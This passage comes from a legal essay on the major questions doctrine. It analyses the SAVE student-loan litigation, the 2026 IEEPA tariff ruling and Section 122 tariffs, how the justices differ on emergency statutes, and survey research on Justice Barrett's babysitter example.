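| $469–519 billion | 2022 cancellation plan | Supreme Court found it major |
| About $98 billion | Payment pause extensions made in fiscal years 2021 and 2022 | No Supreme Court ruling |
| Nearly $50 billion | Rental aid, as a proxy for the eviction moratorium | Supreme Court found it major |
| $1.7 billion | Regulation in *Arizona v. Walsh* (2023) | Federal trial court found it too small |
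| $200 million | Test in a 2023 executive order | White House reviewed rules above it |
| $100 million | Test set by Congress | Congress treats rules above it as significant |

The two lowest amounts are poor guides to whether a question is major, because they are thresholds for giving rules extra review. A doctrine meant for exceptional cases would become routine if every $100 million rule triggered it. That leaves almost no guidance between $1.7 billion and $50 billion, apart from the phrase "billions of dollars" in *King*.

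Capozzi is also a bit more confident about the upper end than the cases justify. Besides money, the justices in the eviction case mentioned that the moratorium covered at least 80% of the country, intruded on landlord and tenant law, which is normally a matter for the states, and threatened violators with up to a year in jail. A $60 billion measure with none of those features and a long record of similar measures behind it would be a different case. Capozzi expects courts to draw the line case by case, which is probably right but gives officials little help in advance.

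### SAVE, a test without an emergency

Ten days after the *Nebraska* ruling, the Department published the final rule for another program, a repayment plan for Direct Loans called Saving on a Valuable Education (SAVE). The Department cited no emergency and based the plan on a 1993 law that requires the Secretary to offer borrowers several ways to repay. Under one of them, income contingent repayment, annual payments vary with the borrower's income over a period "not to exceed 25 years". Every such plan since 1994 had forgiven the balance left at the end of the period, although the 1993 text does not mention doing so.

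The Eighth Circuit's *Missouri v. Trump* (2025) describes how much more generous SAVE was than the plans just before it. Borrowers paid nothing on income up to 225% of the poverty line, compared with 150% under those earlier plans. Those with only undergraduate loans paid 5% of income above that threshold. If this did not cover the month's interest, the Department did not charge the rest. Borrowers of $12,000 or less would have their remaining balance forgiven after 10 years, and each further $1,000 borrowed added a year, up to a limit of 20 or 25 years.

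Under SAVE, the Department expected borrowers to repay $7,000 for every $10,000 they borrowed, down from about $11,800 under earlier plans. By February 2024, SAVE had 7.5 million borrowers, 4.3 million of whom had monthly payments of zero.

The total cost was harder to estimate. In August 2022, when the plan was still a proposal, Smetters estimated $70 billion if people enrolled at the same rate as in existing plans, but thought the extra cost could exceed $450 billion if the Department enrolled borrowers automatically. The National Law Review's *In NCLA Victory, Eighth Circuit Blocks Illegal Biden Admin Plot to Cancel*, a press release from a group that filed briefs against SAVE, gives $475 billion. So even the measure of economic stakes can depend on a guess about how many people will enroll.

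Missouri and six other states sued in April 2024. Missouri again had standing through MOHELA, although MOHELA had just asked the Department to move 1.5 million accounts to other servicers. The trial court blocked the forgiveness part of SAVE that June. The Department then went back to an older plan's forgiveness terms and kept the rest of SAVE. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Missouri v. Biden* describes this combination as the reason the Eighth Circuit issued a broader injunction in August. The Supreme Court declined to lift that injunction.

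In its February 2025 opinion, the Eighth Circuit started with the text, as Roberts had. The other repayment plans in the 1993 list all require full repayment. When Congress wanted forgiveness, it said so explicitly. In 2007, for example, it created a separate income-based plan under which the Secretary must "repay or cancel" the balance after enough payments. Congress would hardly have needed that plan, or the one that forgives public servants' loans after ten years, if the Secretary could already forgive loans after any period he chose.

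The government had a decent reply based on another 2007 amendment, which counts months of economic hardship, when a borrower may stop paying, toward the 25-year maximum. Counting those months helps the borrower if the remaining debt is forgiven at the end, but if full repayment is due then, each month of hardship leaves less time to pay the same debt. The court answered that Congress may have wanted its money back on schedule, and that a struggling borrower could switch to the income-based plan. That is possible, but it would make the amendment an odd way to help people in hardship.

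The judges then cited *Nebraska*, writing that even if the government's reading were plausible, they would expect stronger signs that Congress had granted so much power. They added that SAVE had an "even greater economic impact" than the HEROES Act plan, but gave no figure at that point. The doctrine thus played the same supporting role as in Roberts's opinion, and the absence of an emergency made no visible difference.

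*Nebraska* and the case over income contingent repayment plans suggest that a lack of precedent hurts an agency more than a long record helps it. In *Nebraska*, the Secretary lost partly because nobody had canceled debt under the HEROES Act before. In the repayment case, the Department had been promising forgiveness under income contingent plans for three decades, but the court dismissed this as a "consistently wrong interpretation". That was partly fair, since no earlier plan had offered forgiveness after only ten years.

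SAVE also shows that a ruling based on a statute's text can limit an agency's power more than one based on the stakes. A court worried only about cost could have rejected SAVE's new terms and left the older, cheaper practice alone. The Eighth Circuit held that the 1993 law probably allows no forgiveness under income-contingent plans, so its reasoning applied to every such plan since 1994.

The new Trump administration did not seek further review, and on July 4, 2025 the President signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which phases out the SAVE plan. That December, in the U.S. Department of Education's *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2025), the Department and the states announced a settlement and asked the trial court to vacate the rule. The Justice Department said in the motion that it does not think the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts vacate rules, but it agreed not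 to press the point in this case.

Judge John Ross of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused the request on February 27, 2026, and dismissed the case as moot. He reasoned in *Missouri v. Trump* that a federal court can decide only real disputes, and that these parties wanted the same thing. A group of borrowers then sued in Washington, D.C., arguing that the dismissal should have restarted SAVE at once, according to *State of Missouri et al v. Trump et al*, the case page on the legal news service Law360.

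Hours later, on March 9, the Eighth Circuit (2026) reversed Ross in a judgment of a few lines and told him to enter the order the parties had requested. He did so the next day. The order, *Missouri v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2026), vacates the whole SAVE rule except one unchallenged provision, which counts months of paused payments toward income-driven plans.

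Protect Borrowers' *In Shocking Reversal, Eighth Circuit Orders Lower Court to Bless Back-Room Settlement* (2026) objects that the courts ended SAVE without deciding whether it was lawful. This is true of the final judgment, because both sides had agreed to it. But the Eighth Circuit had already held in 2025 that the states would probably win, after the Biden administration had defended the plan in full.

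## Whether emergency statutes are read differently: the 2026 tariff ruling

SAVE failed for much the same reasons as the 2022 plan, even though the Department had cited no emergency for it. Government lawyers have argued that courts should treat emergency statutes differently. Nobody can foresee emergencies in detail, they say, so Congress deliberately writes these statutes broadly, and judges who demand precise language defeat the statutes' purpose. The Biden administration made this argument for canceling student debt, and the Trump administration made nearly the same one for its tariffs. Both lost, but the justices divided over the tariffs in a way that leaves it partly open whether emergency statutes should be read differently.

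### The case for an exception

Catherine Le makes this argument more fully in *Major Questions in Crisis Governance*. She takes from the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt the idea that a true emergency is by nature something nobody has planned for. Congress cannot write detailed instructions for a crisis it has not imagined, and it moves slowly once the crisis arrives. An agency can act at once, but the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress first, and Le thinks an agency will often lack that authorization in a real crisis.

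In two earlier crises, officials relied on old statutes. After September 11, the Bush administration used a 1977 law written for a different purpose to cut off al Qaeda's funds. In 2008, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve used a strained reading of a 1932 law to rescue the insurer AIG. Le takes these examples from the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They expected courts to go along with such measures because judges lack the political standing to block them, but Le points out that the pandemic cases proved Posner and Vermeule wrong.

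An obvious reply is that Congress can act quickly when it wants to. It passed the CARES Act two weeks after President Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency. Le could answer that DeVos had paused loan payments a week before the Act passed. But the need for speed is a weak justification for the 2022 plan, because Secretary Cardona announced it 29 months into the emergency, which was plenty of time to ask Congress for a new law.

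Le also assumes that if Congress could not foresee a crisis, it could not foresee the remedy. Nobody in 2003 could have predicted COVID-19, but canceling student debt was a familiar idea, and members had complained in the 2001 debate that the bill did not do it. Congress could have added the word "cancel" without knowing what the next emergency would be. Her argument is stronger when the remedy is also new. For example, the Congress of 1977 could hardly have listed training AI models among the things a President might need to stop.

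Le would keep the doctrine but change it for emergencies. Courts would ask whether the agency's statute gives it emergency powers, whether the measure is temporary in both duration and effect, whether it falls within the agency's expertise, and whether voters gave the President a mandate for it. The loan plan would have struggled to meet the requirement of temporary effects because debt cancellation is permanent.

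### The tariffs and the emergencies behind them

The tariff case concerned IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977. To use it, a President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States, and declare a national emergency. The President may then take certain actions toward property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, including to "regulate … importation" of it.

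According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs before 2025. On February 1 of that year, President Trump cited illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China as the reason for a 25% tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a 10% tariff on most Chinese goods. On April 2 he declared another emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits and announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of them. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

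Small businesses and twelve states sued. They won in the lower courts, but those courts put their rulings on hold, so importers kept paying. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), issued on February 20, held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. (The Court ruled on this in a companion case, *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*. It ordered the dismissal of the *Learning Resources* suit itself, because the two businesses had filed it in the wrong court.)

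### One verb among nine

IEEPA lets the President "investigate", "block", "regulate", "direct", "compel", "nullify", "void", "prevent" or "prohibit" the transactions it covers. The government relied only on "regulate". The dictionary definition the government preferred includes "control" and "adjust by rule", and a tariff can control how much of something people import.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, agreed that taxes can regulate but found that Congress does not use the word "regulate" to hand over the power to tax. Many statutes let officials regulate something, and the government could not name one that also lets them tax it. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. When Congress does let the President set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and attaches conditions such as a maximum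 rate, a time limit or a prior investigation.

The neighboring verbs supported this reading. Each lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners, as when one President blocked diamonds from an insurgent regime in Sierra Leone, but none lets him raise money. In a separate opinion, Justice Kagan counted 99 possible actions under IEEPA, which combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, and found that none of the 98 besides the disputed one brings in revenue. Roberts added that IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the law would be unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

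The government answered that "regulate" must cover everything between "compel" and "prohibit", and that a tariff is milder than a ban. Roberts replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" because they take money from American importers for the Treasury. In his view, they do not fall between the two, so a power to ban imports does not include a power to tax them.

The Office of Legal Counsel had made a similar argument about "waive" and "modify". In both cases the government said that a large power includes the smaller ones, and Roberts answered that the measure was different in kind, a new program in 2023 and a tax in 2026. His answer is more convincing about tariffs, because the Constitution lists taxing as a separate power, while the Court had to draw the line between a waiver and a new program itself.

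### A ban on imports but not a one-dollar tariff

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the majority's reading produced an absurd result. Nobody disputed that IEEPA lets a President block all imports from China, but under that reading it does not allow even a $1 tariff on them.

The result is odd, but Congress could have had a reason for it. A ban brings in no money, so a President is less tempted to keep it after the threat has passed than to keep a tariff, which gives the government income it may not want to lose.

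Kavanaugh's better evidence was the history of the wording. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% surcharge on most imports. The government later defended it under the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older law that also used the words "regulate" and "importation", and an appeals court upheld it in 1975. Congress copied the wording into IEEPA in 1977, and Kavanaugh thought that anyone paying attention then would have understood it to include tariffs.

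Roberts replied that one ruling from a specialized appeals court, which had limited the ruling's reach, was not enough to fix the meaning of a phrase. Nixon had first cited other laws for the surcharge, which lasted less than five months. The two sides also disagreed about whether Congress had approved of how Presidents used the older law. A 1977 House report complained that Presidents had turned it into something "quite different from what was envisioned in 1917", which suggests disapproval. Kavanaugh answered that Congress was cutting back presidential power throughout the 1970s and still kept these words.

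He also relied on *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), in which the justices unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports". Roberts distinguished that law partly because it let the President take whatever action "he deems necessary", which he called sweeping language that IEEPA lacks. The HEROES Act has nearly the same phrase, but the Court still struck down the loan plan. Broad language about the official's judgment therefore seems to help the government only when the statute's verb already covers the type of action.

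### What six justices agreed on and what only three did

The vote was six to three on the result, but the justices formed three groups of three.

| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, with no exception for emergency statutes |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the answer |
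| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Satisfied by clear text, and does not apply to foreign affairs anyway |

Six justices supported the part of Roberts's opinion that interprets "regulate", so that part is binding. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in the part that applies the major questions doctrine, which includes the statement that emergency statutes get no exception. Arnold & Porter calls that statement a "holding" that lawyers can use in other cases. Lawyers can quote it, but it is not a holding of the Court because only three justices supported it.

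Kavanaugh doubted that six justices agreed on the text, writing that only Kagan's group thought the ordinary meaning of the phrase excluded tariffs. That count seems too low, since Barrett wrote that the "most natural reading" of IEEPA does not include tariffs. Law professor Ronald Levin also points out in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review) that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without the doctrine.

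The lack of three more votes matters less than it might seem, because *Nebraska* had already dealt with domestic emergency statutes and is the better authority on them. The government argued in 2023 that the "whole point" of the HEROES Act was to give the Secretary discretion in emergencies nobody could foresee. Six justices rejected that argument and required clear authorization from Congress. All six took part in the tariff case, and none disowned the earlier ruling. Kavanaugh called himself a strong supporter of the doctrine and did not ask for a general emergency exception.

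Roberts gave a fuller reason in 2026 for refusing the exception. He wrote that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", quoting Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. The first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the hostages in Iran, is still in force more than forty years later. Gorsuch added an example from private law, an English case of 1841 in which the manager of a mine had borrowed money on the owner's credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court there held that he had no power to do so, because nobody had expressly given it to him.

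Elena Chachko, a law professor at Berkeley, reports in Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* that the United States has 54 active national emergencies, up from about 30 in 2013. Before 2010 almost all declarations concerned traditional foreign threats, such as terrorism and hostile states. Thirteen declarations in the last five years dealt at least partly with domestic matters, such as supply chains and immigration. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the President can veto, so in practice it needs two thirds of both houses.

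These figures weaken the case for an exception, which is based on the idea of a sudden crisis that leaves Congress no time to act. Many declared emergencies last for years. Kavanaugh replied that Congress has other ways to resist, such as refusing to fund a policy. That is true, but refusing to fund it means a budget fight, and a President who has already acted can wait to see whether Congress is willing to have one.

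In *Nebraska*, Kagan stressed that Congress gave the Secretary broad power because emergencies are unpredictable. In the tariff case, she accepted that IEEPA grants generous emergency powers but still found, without relying on the major questions doctrine, that they did not include the power to impose tariffs. (Gorsuch accused her of inconsistency, as part of a wider argument about what the doctrine is for.) So even the justices most willing to read emergency powers broadly did not treat an emergency as a reason to stretch a statute's verb beyond its meaning.

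### Foreign affairs

Kavanaugh did want an exception for foreign affairs. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and he gave two reasons not to start. Courts have long let Congress give the President wide discretion in foreign affairs, so the usual concern about delegating lawmaking power is weaker there. Congress also tends to word these statutes broadly on purpose, because the President needs room to negotiate and respond.

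Kavanaugh's main example under IEEPA was *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). President Reagan had suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran to settle the hostage crisis. The Court upheld the suspension even though it acknowledged that IEEPA did not specifically authorize it, partly because Congress had long accepted that Presidents settle such claims. Kavanaugh thought the Court would almost certainly have ruled against Reagan if it had required clear authorization.

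Roberts and Gorsuch replied that a President has some power of his own over foreign relations, such as settling claims with other governments, but none over peacetime tariffs, as the government had conceded. Gorsuch would therefore relax the major questions doctrine only where a statute overlaps with the President's own constitutional powers. He worried that Kavanaugh's exception had no clear limit, since climate change and pandemics cross borders too. Kavanaugh thought Gorsuch's test would be chaotic, because lawyers have never agreed on which powers are "inherent".

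Gorsuch's test fits this case better. American importers paid the tariffs, and Kavanaugh himself accepted that such measures have large effects at home. If a foreign purpose were enough, a President could avoid the doctrine by describing a domestic policy as leverage over another country. But Gorsuch's test would be hard to apply to export controls or sanctions, where Congress and the President both have a plausible claim to authority.

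Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. His own group wants an exception, and Kagan's rejects the doctrine altogether. He called the matter "at least an open question". His count is fair, but it gives a President little assurance, because Kagan's group can still rule against the government on an ordinary reading of the statute, as it did here.

Thomas joined Kavanaugh's dissent and added a constitutional theory. He thinks Congress may not delegate, even explicitly, its "core legislative power", meaning the power to make rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. Importing goods was historically a privilege, he argued, so Congress may let the President set duties on imports. He listed early laws that gave the executive similar freedom, such as one from 1790 that let the President borrow up to $12 million. His theory supports the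 President's power over imports but would limit the powers Congress could give him within the country.

### The two cases compared

| | Student loans (2023) | Tariffs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "waive or modify" | "regulate" |
| Object | Rules of federal student aid | Importation of property with a foreign interest |
| Emergency cited | COVID-19 | Drug trafficking; trade deficits |
| Sum the Court cited | $430 billion in loans | $4 trillion in deficit reduction; $15 trillion in trade deals |
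| Past practice | Small waivers and a long payment pause, but no mass cancellation | Frequent sanctions, but no tariffs |
| Congress's control of money | Government gives up money it is owed | Government raises money through a tax |
| Votes for applying the doctrine | Six | Three |

Roberts wrote that the stakes of the tariffs "dwarf" those of earlier cases. The trillions of dollars at stake come from the government's own projections, which it had cited to show the tariffs' value. Importers had paid much less. Customs officials expect to refund about $166 billion, by Chachko's account, while The Regulatory Review puts collections at more than $200 billion. Either figure is less than half of what the loan plan would have canceled, but both are far above the $50 billion benchmark from the eviction case, so the choice of figure would not have changed the outcome.

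The lack of precedent counts for more in the tariff case than in Nebraska. Secretaries of Education had little occasion to grant large relief under the HEROES Act before the pandemic, but Presidents have invoked IEEPA more than 70 times. None of the eight Presidents between 1977 and 2024 used it for tariffs, and when they wanted tariffs, they used other laws. Kavanaugh objected that IEEPA is not a "use-it-or-lose-it" power and that few of those emergencies had called for tariffs. This is a good point about emergency laws in general, but it is more convincing for a law that officials have rarely needed.

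Both cases involved public money, and Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine applies "with particular force" when the executive claims part of Congress's power over taxing and spending. But the doctrine also covers rules that neither tax nor spend, such as the federal vaccine rule and the coal rule in *West Virginia*, both of which failed under it. It would therefore still apply to an order halting frontier AI, though without the extra caution Roberts called for when public money is involved.

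The justices did not decide in either case whether the measure suited the emergency. The tariff plaintiffs argued that trade deficits were not an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and the President's own description of them as "persistent" gave that argument some force. The majority did not rule on it because, as in *Nebraska*, the meaning of the statute's verb was enough to decide the case. The Court has therefore still said little about how bad or how sudden an emergency must be.

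Courts stopped the loan plan before the Department had canceled any debt, but the tariffs ran for about a year. The government used them in trade negotiations during that time, and the ruling then led to thousands of refund claims. An emergency measure that is later ruled unlawful can still achieve much of its purpose if courts leave it in place while they decide.

### Comparing the emergency power with ordinary laws

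Chachko agrees with Le that the major questions doctrine is a poor fit for emergencies. A serious emergency measure is almost always of great economic and political significance, and Congress keeps emergency laws vague so that they can cover surprises. But she welcomes the recent rulings and wants to support them with a different rule, which she calls "authority-matching". When a President uses a broad emergency law in a new way, judges would ask whether a more specific law normally governs the subject. If one does, they would presume that the emergency law does not let the President get around it.

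Authority-matching works well for the tariffs because several trade laws set out when a President may impose them, how high they may go and how long they may last. Kagan similarly wrote that the government's reading would let any President escape those limits just by identifying a foreign threat. Authority-matching also answers part of Le's worry, because the emergency power would remain available where Congress had not legislated at all.

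Chachko's rule works less well for student loans, although she lists *Nebraska* among her examples. Title IV contains specific rules on canceling loans, but the HEROES Act's "notwithstanding" clause lets the Secretary depart from them. IEEPA has no such clause for tariffs. A court applying Chachko's rule to student loans would have to decide how much of that permission to honor, which again depends on what "waive" and "modify" mean.

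### The next tariffs and the next ruling

Kavanaugh predicted that the President could replace most of the tariffs by using other laws. Within days, the administration tried this by imposing a 10% surcharge on imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a surcharge of up to 15%, for no more than 150 days, to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits.

On May 7, a divided panel of the Court of International Trade ruled against the President again, over the new tariffs, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026). TaxProf Blog's *Section 122 tariffs ruled unlawful* (2026) explains that some commentators had thought his legal case was stronger this time because Section 122 expressly lets him impose tariffs.

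The dispute was now about the conditions for using the power, rather than the power itself. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn, the President's proclamation had cited deficits in trade and in the current account, a broader measure that includes investment income. Two of the three judges held that these are not balance-of-payments deficits under the statute. Talking Points Memo's *Court Permanently Blocks Trump’s Newest Tariffs, Orders More Tariff Refunds* reports that the judges also referred to the February ruling and stressed that a President needs explicit approval from Congress and must meet the criteria in the law.

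This approach to the facts is stricter than the one the Supreme Court took in either emergency case. Section 122 does not depend on a declared national emergency, so the ruling does not establish that judges will second-guess such a declaration. But it does suggest that a clear grant of power may not be enough if the statute also describes the problem the power is meant to address. A precise statute gives a President who relies on it a stronger claim to the power, but it also gives challengers more conditions to test.

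The ruling had little immediate effect. Jerrod Weaver reports in *CIT Limits Injunction in Section 122 Tariff Case*, a notice for a foundry trade group, that the court protected only the three plaintiffs who had won. *Trump v. CASA* encourages such narrow orders. An appeals court then paused even that order while it considered the government's appeal. These tariffs began in February, so the 150-day limit would have ended them in July unless Congress extended them, whereas the tariffs under IEEPA had no end date.

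## Whether the doctrine describes ordinary reading or protects Congress

Section 122 expressly authorizes a surcharge on imports. Many emergency laws use more general words, such as "waive", "modify" or "regulate". How much those words authorize depends partly on why courts require clear authorization for major measures.

Lawyers usually divide the rules for reading statutes, called canons, into linguistic and substantive ones. A linguistic canon is a guide to what words ordinarily mean in context. *In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Capozzi, 2025) gives the example of a spouse's request for "milk, cereal, and other such products", which you wouldn't take to include a car. A substantive canon protects a value outside the text. For example, courts will not apply a law to past conduct unless Congress clearly said so.

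If the major questions doctrine is linguistic, the government should win whenever the best reading of a statute grants the power, even in general words, whereas under a substantive doctrine the government can lose despite having the better reading.

### Gorsuch's rule for protecting Congress

Justice Neil Gorsuch gave his fullest defense of the substantive view in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case. His argument has four steps:

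1. The Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress, so officials who use power under a statute are acting as Congress's agents.
2. No statute can foresee everything. Congress therefore sometimes writes broadly, and officials are tempted to exploit the loose wording.
3. Once a court accepts a doubtful claim to power, Congress can hardly take the power back, because the President can veto the repeal.
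4. Courts should therefore require clear authority before they accept a claim to an extraordinary power.

The third step is the most persuasive. An employer can dismiss an agent who oversteps, but Congress, which can give a President power by a simple majority, needs two thirds of both houses to take it back if he vetoes the repeal. Amar and Mazzone (2026) find this compelling in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*, though Amar had made the same argument in a brief in the case.

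Gorsuch also argued that the principle is old. In 1786 an English court ruled against the Company of Cutlers, which had seized some badly made forks. Parliament had given the company broad authority over its members, but the court held that a power to confiscate goods had to be "expressly given". In 1857 an Alabama court freed a man whom the town of Cahaba had imprisoned over a $1,000 liquor license. The town's charter let it license liquor sales, but the court thought a fee that high amounted to a ban, and the town needed an express grant of power to impose one.

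These cases show that judges have long wanted express words for unusual powers. They don't settle whether the doctrine describes ordinary reading or protects Congress, because if everyone expected express words, that expectation was also part of how people ordinarily read a charter.

Gorsuch accepts that his rule can override a statute's natural reading. In 2000, the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, although nicotine fits the statute's definition of a drug. He thinks common sense would have favored the agency in that case and several others, and that only a "dice-loading" rule explains why it lost. He also wrote that such rules require specific rather than general language. That test is hard for an emergency law to pass.

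### Barrett's babysitter

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Nebraska* and wrote a separate opinion defending the doctrine as a linguistic canon. As a textualist, she thinks judges should give a law the meaning a reasonable reader would find in its words, so she is wary of rules that make judges choose a worse reading.

Barrett starts from the fact that people don't read literally. A law against drawing blood in the streets doesn't apply to a surgeon treating a patient. Readers use context, and she thinks a statute's context includes the Constitution. Someone who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress would expect Congress to make the "big-time policy calls" itself, and so would doubt that vague wording lets an agency make them.

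Barrett illustrated this with a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. The children do have fun, but Barrett thinks a reasonable person would not take the parent's words to allow such a trip.

More context could change the answer. Barrett does not require explicit permission, and she wrote in 2026 that "less obvious" clues can be enough. For instance, a parent who left park tickets on the kitchen table would have given such a clue.

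### Kagan's objection

Justice Elena Kagan thinks the doctrine takes away powers that Congress meant to give. Members of Congress often know they lack the expertise to regulate a subject well, and they can't predict how circumstances will change, so they write broadly on purpose. In her view, a judge should read the provision, look at the rest of the statute and apply a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress usually delegates. If the result is a broad power, the judge should accept it.

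On this view, demanding extra clarity after Congress has passed a law changes that law. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Justice Kagan called doctrines like this one "get-out-of-text-free cards". Rodriguez, in *MQD is the tail; textualism is the dog*, shares her other criticisms of the doctrine but thinks its supporters see no real conflict between the doctrine and textualism.

The three justices would treat a broadly worded emergency statute differently.

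| Justice | If the best reading grants the power, but only in general words | What the emergency adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | The government probably loses | Little, since the President usually declares it himself |
| Barrett | The government can win if other clues support it | Possibly some context |
| Kagan | The government wins | A sign that Congress wanted to give broad power |

### The babysitter in an emergency

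Barrett's example involves no emergency, so it doesn't quite match the HEROES Act. Suppose instead the parent says, "Keep the kids safe, and in an emergency use the card for whatever you think is necessary." On Saturday night a storm cuts off the heat, and the parent doesn't answer the phone. The babysitter drives the children two hours to a hotel.

This may cost as much as the hotel at the amusement park, but hardly anyone would object. The parent still gave only a general instruction and didn't mention hotels. People expect emergencies to require big steps, so a big step doesn't seem surprising.

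Intuitions shift again if we change other facts:

- **The parent can be reached.** Most people would now expect the babysitter to call before spending the money.
- **The babysitter also buys two-day park passes.** The storm explains the hotel room but not the passes.
- **The heat comes back on Sunday, but they stay all week.** The permission seems to have run out.
- **The babysitter has a new heating system installed.** This deals with the emergency, but it is permanent, and the parent would probably want to make that decision.

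Each change resembles an objection to the student loan plan. The administration had about 19 months to get a law through Congress, the plan covered people the pandemic hadn't hurt, the emergency was fading, and cancellation was permanent. Common sense seems to depend on urgency and fit at least as much as on size.

This is a problem for Barrett. If the doctrine reflects how people understand instructions, they should expect broader powers in a real emergency, at least for measures suited to it. Yet she joined the part of Roberts's tariff opinion that refused any exception for emergency statutes. She could answer that an emergency is one clue among several, and that it was a weak one for both the loans and the tariffs. But then the refusal should apply with less force in the first week of a disaster, when the emergency is a stronger clue.

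Gorsuch has less trouble here because his rule does not depend on what people expect. He cited the 1841 English mine case, in which even a sudden emergency did not let a manager borrow on the owner's credit. But the manager is more like a babysitter who takes out a loan in the parent's name, and many people would object to that even during a storm.

### What survey participants thought

In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) tested the original example on Americans recruited online. Each participant read that a parent had hired a babysitter for the weekend, handed over a credit card and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Participants then read one of five endings, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the babysitter's response was from 1 to 7.

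The first survey had 475 usable responses. After critics objected that parents should have been asked, the researchers ran a follow-up with 445 participants, 38% of whom had children.

| What the babysitter did | Violated (first survey) | Violated (follow-up) | Violated (parents in follow-up) | Reasonableness (first survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.8 |
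| Played cards and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 26% | 5.8 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and hotel | 8% | 8% | 7% | 4.7 |
| Rented a movie that only the babysitter watched | 85% | 81% | 79% | 3.3 |
| Hired an entertainer with a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 18% | 3.1 |

Participants thought the amusement park was a less reasonable choice than pizza, but over 90% thought it followed the instruction. They generally thought the option involving the alligator did too. They were much less likely to accept spending the money on something else, and about half of the first group thought that doing too little also broke the instruction. That last result is some evidence against the view that people read broad instructions cautiously.

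A separate experiment with 469 people tested a related argument by the law professor Ilan Wurman, who thinks people find words less clear when more depends on them. Participants read about Bob, who says he knows his bank will be open on Saturday. In one version little depends on it, and in the other an important check will bounce if he is wrong. When the stakes were high, 86% agreed that Bob's statement was true, compared with 95% when they were low. The researchers then showed participants one of four versions of the bank's rule on opening hours. The stakes did not affect whether people found the rule clear. In a follow-up, the researchers also asked whether the rule was clear to Bob himself and again found no effect.

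Defenders of the doctrine had several replies. Josh Blackman argued on The Volokh Conspiracy that even a regular nanny would need express permission for a road trip with a hotel stay. Only 7% of the parents in the follow-up agreed, though the sample was small, with about 170 parents spread over five endings.

Wurman objected to the word "violated", because a babysitter who takes children to an amusement park has literally made sure they had fun. The follow-up therefore asked two more questions about the trip. Of about 90 respondents, 85% said the instruction "authorized" the trip, but only 57% thought an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it. With so few respondents, 57% is hard to distinguish from an even split.

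The 57% result helps Barrett most, because her theory is about a reasonable reader. But she asked whether the trip was "consistent with the parent's instruction", which is much closer to the wording Wurman disliked. The surveys are strong evidence that the example is not common sense in the way she suggested, but weaker evidence that most people would read it the opposite way.

Squitieri's *Placing Legal Context in Context* makes a more basic objection, that Barrett's canon depends on the legal context of a delegation, which ordinary readers may not consider. This is fair to her opinion, which relied on the Constitution as well as on the babysitter example. Tobia and colleagues answer that trained lawyers disagree about how much power Congress may delegate, and that a judge who can credit the "ordinary reader" with any amount of legal knowledge is hardly constrained by that reader. Squitieri's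 defense also makes the babysitter example largely irrelevant, since Article I doesn't govern what parents delegate to babysitters.

Capozzi cites a 2013 survey by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman, in which most congressional staff respondents did not think ambiguous statutes conveyed important powers. This gives some support to the doctrine as a guess about what drafters intend, but it helps Barrett's argument less, because textualists usually care how a reader would understand a law.

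### What the justices told one another in 2026

Gorsuch agreed with Barrett on the result in the tariff case but spent several pages criticizing her theory. He objected that she had "offered no evidence" about what people expect from delegations. He also thought the babysitter example worked only because of a substantive norm that people acting for others need clear permission to do something extraordinary. He pointed out that the trip might be fine if one parent left the children with the other parent, and that the answer would be far from obvious in a kibbutz, where the community raises children together.

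These variations don't help decide between the two theories, because who is speaking to whom is part of the context of any instruction, and Barrett had already agreed that the other parent would be a different case. The surveys also count against Gorsuch's view that the norm about babysitters is "deeply rooted" in American society, since most participants did not apply it.

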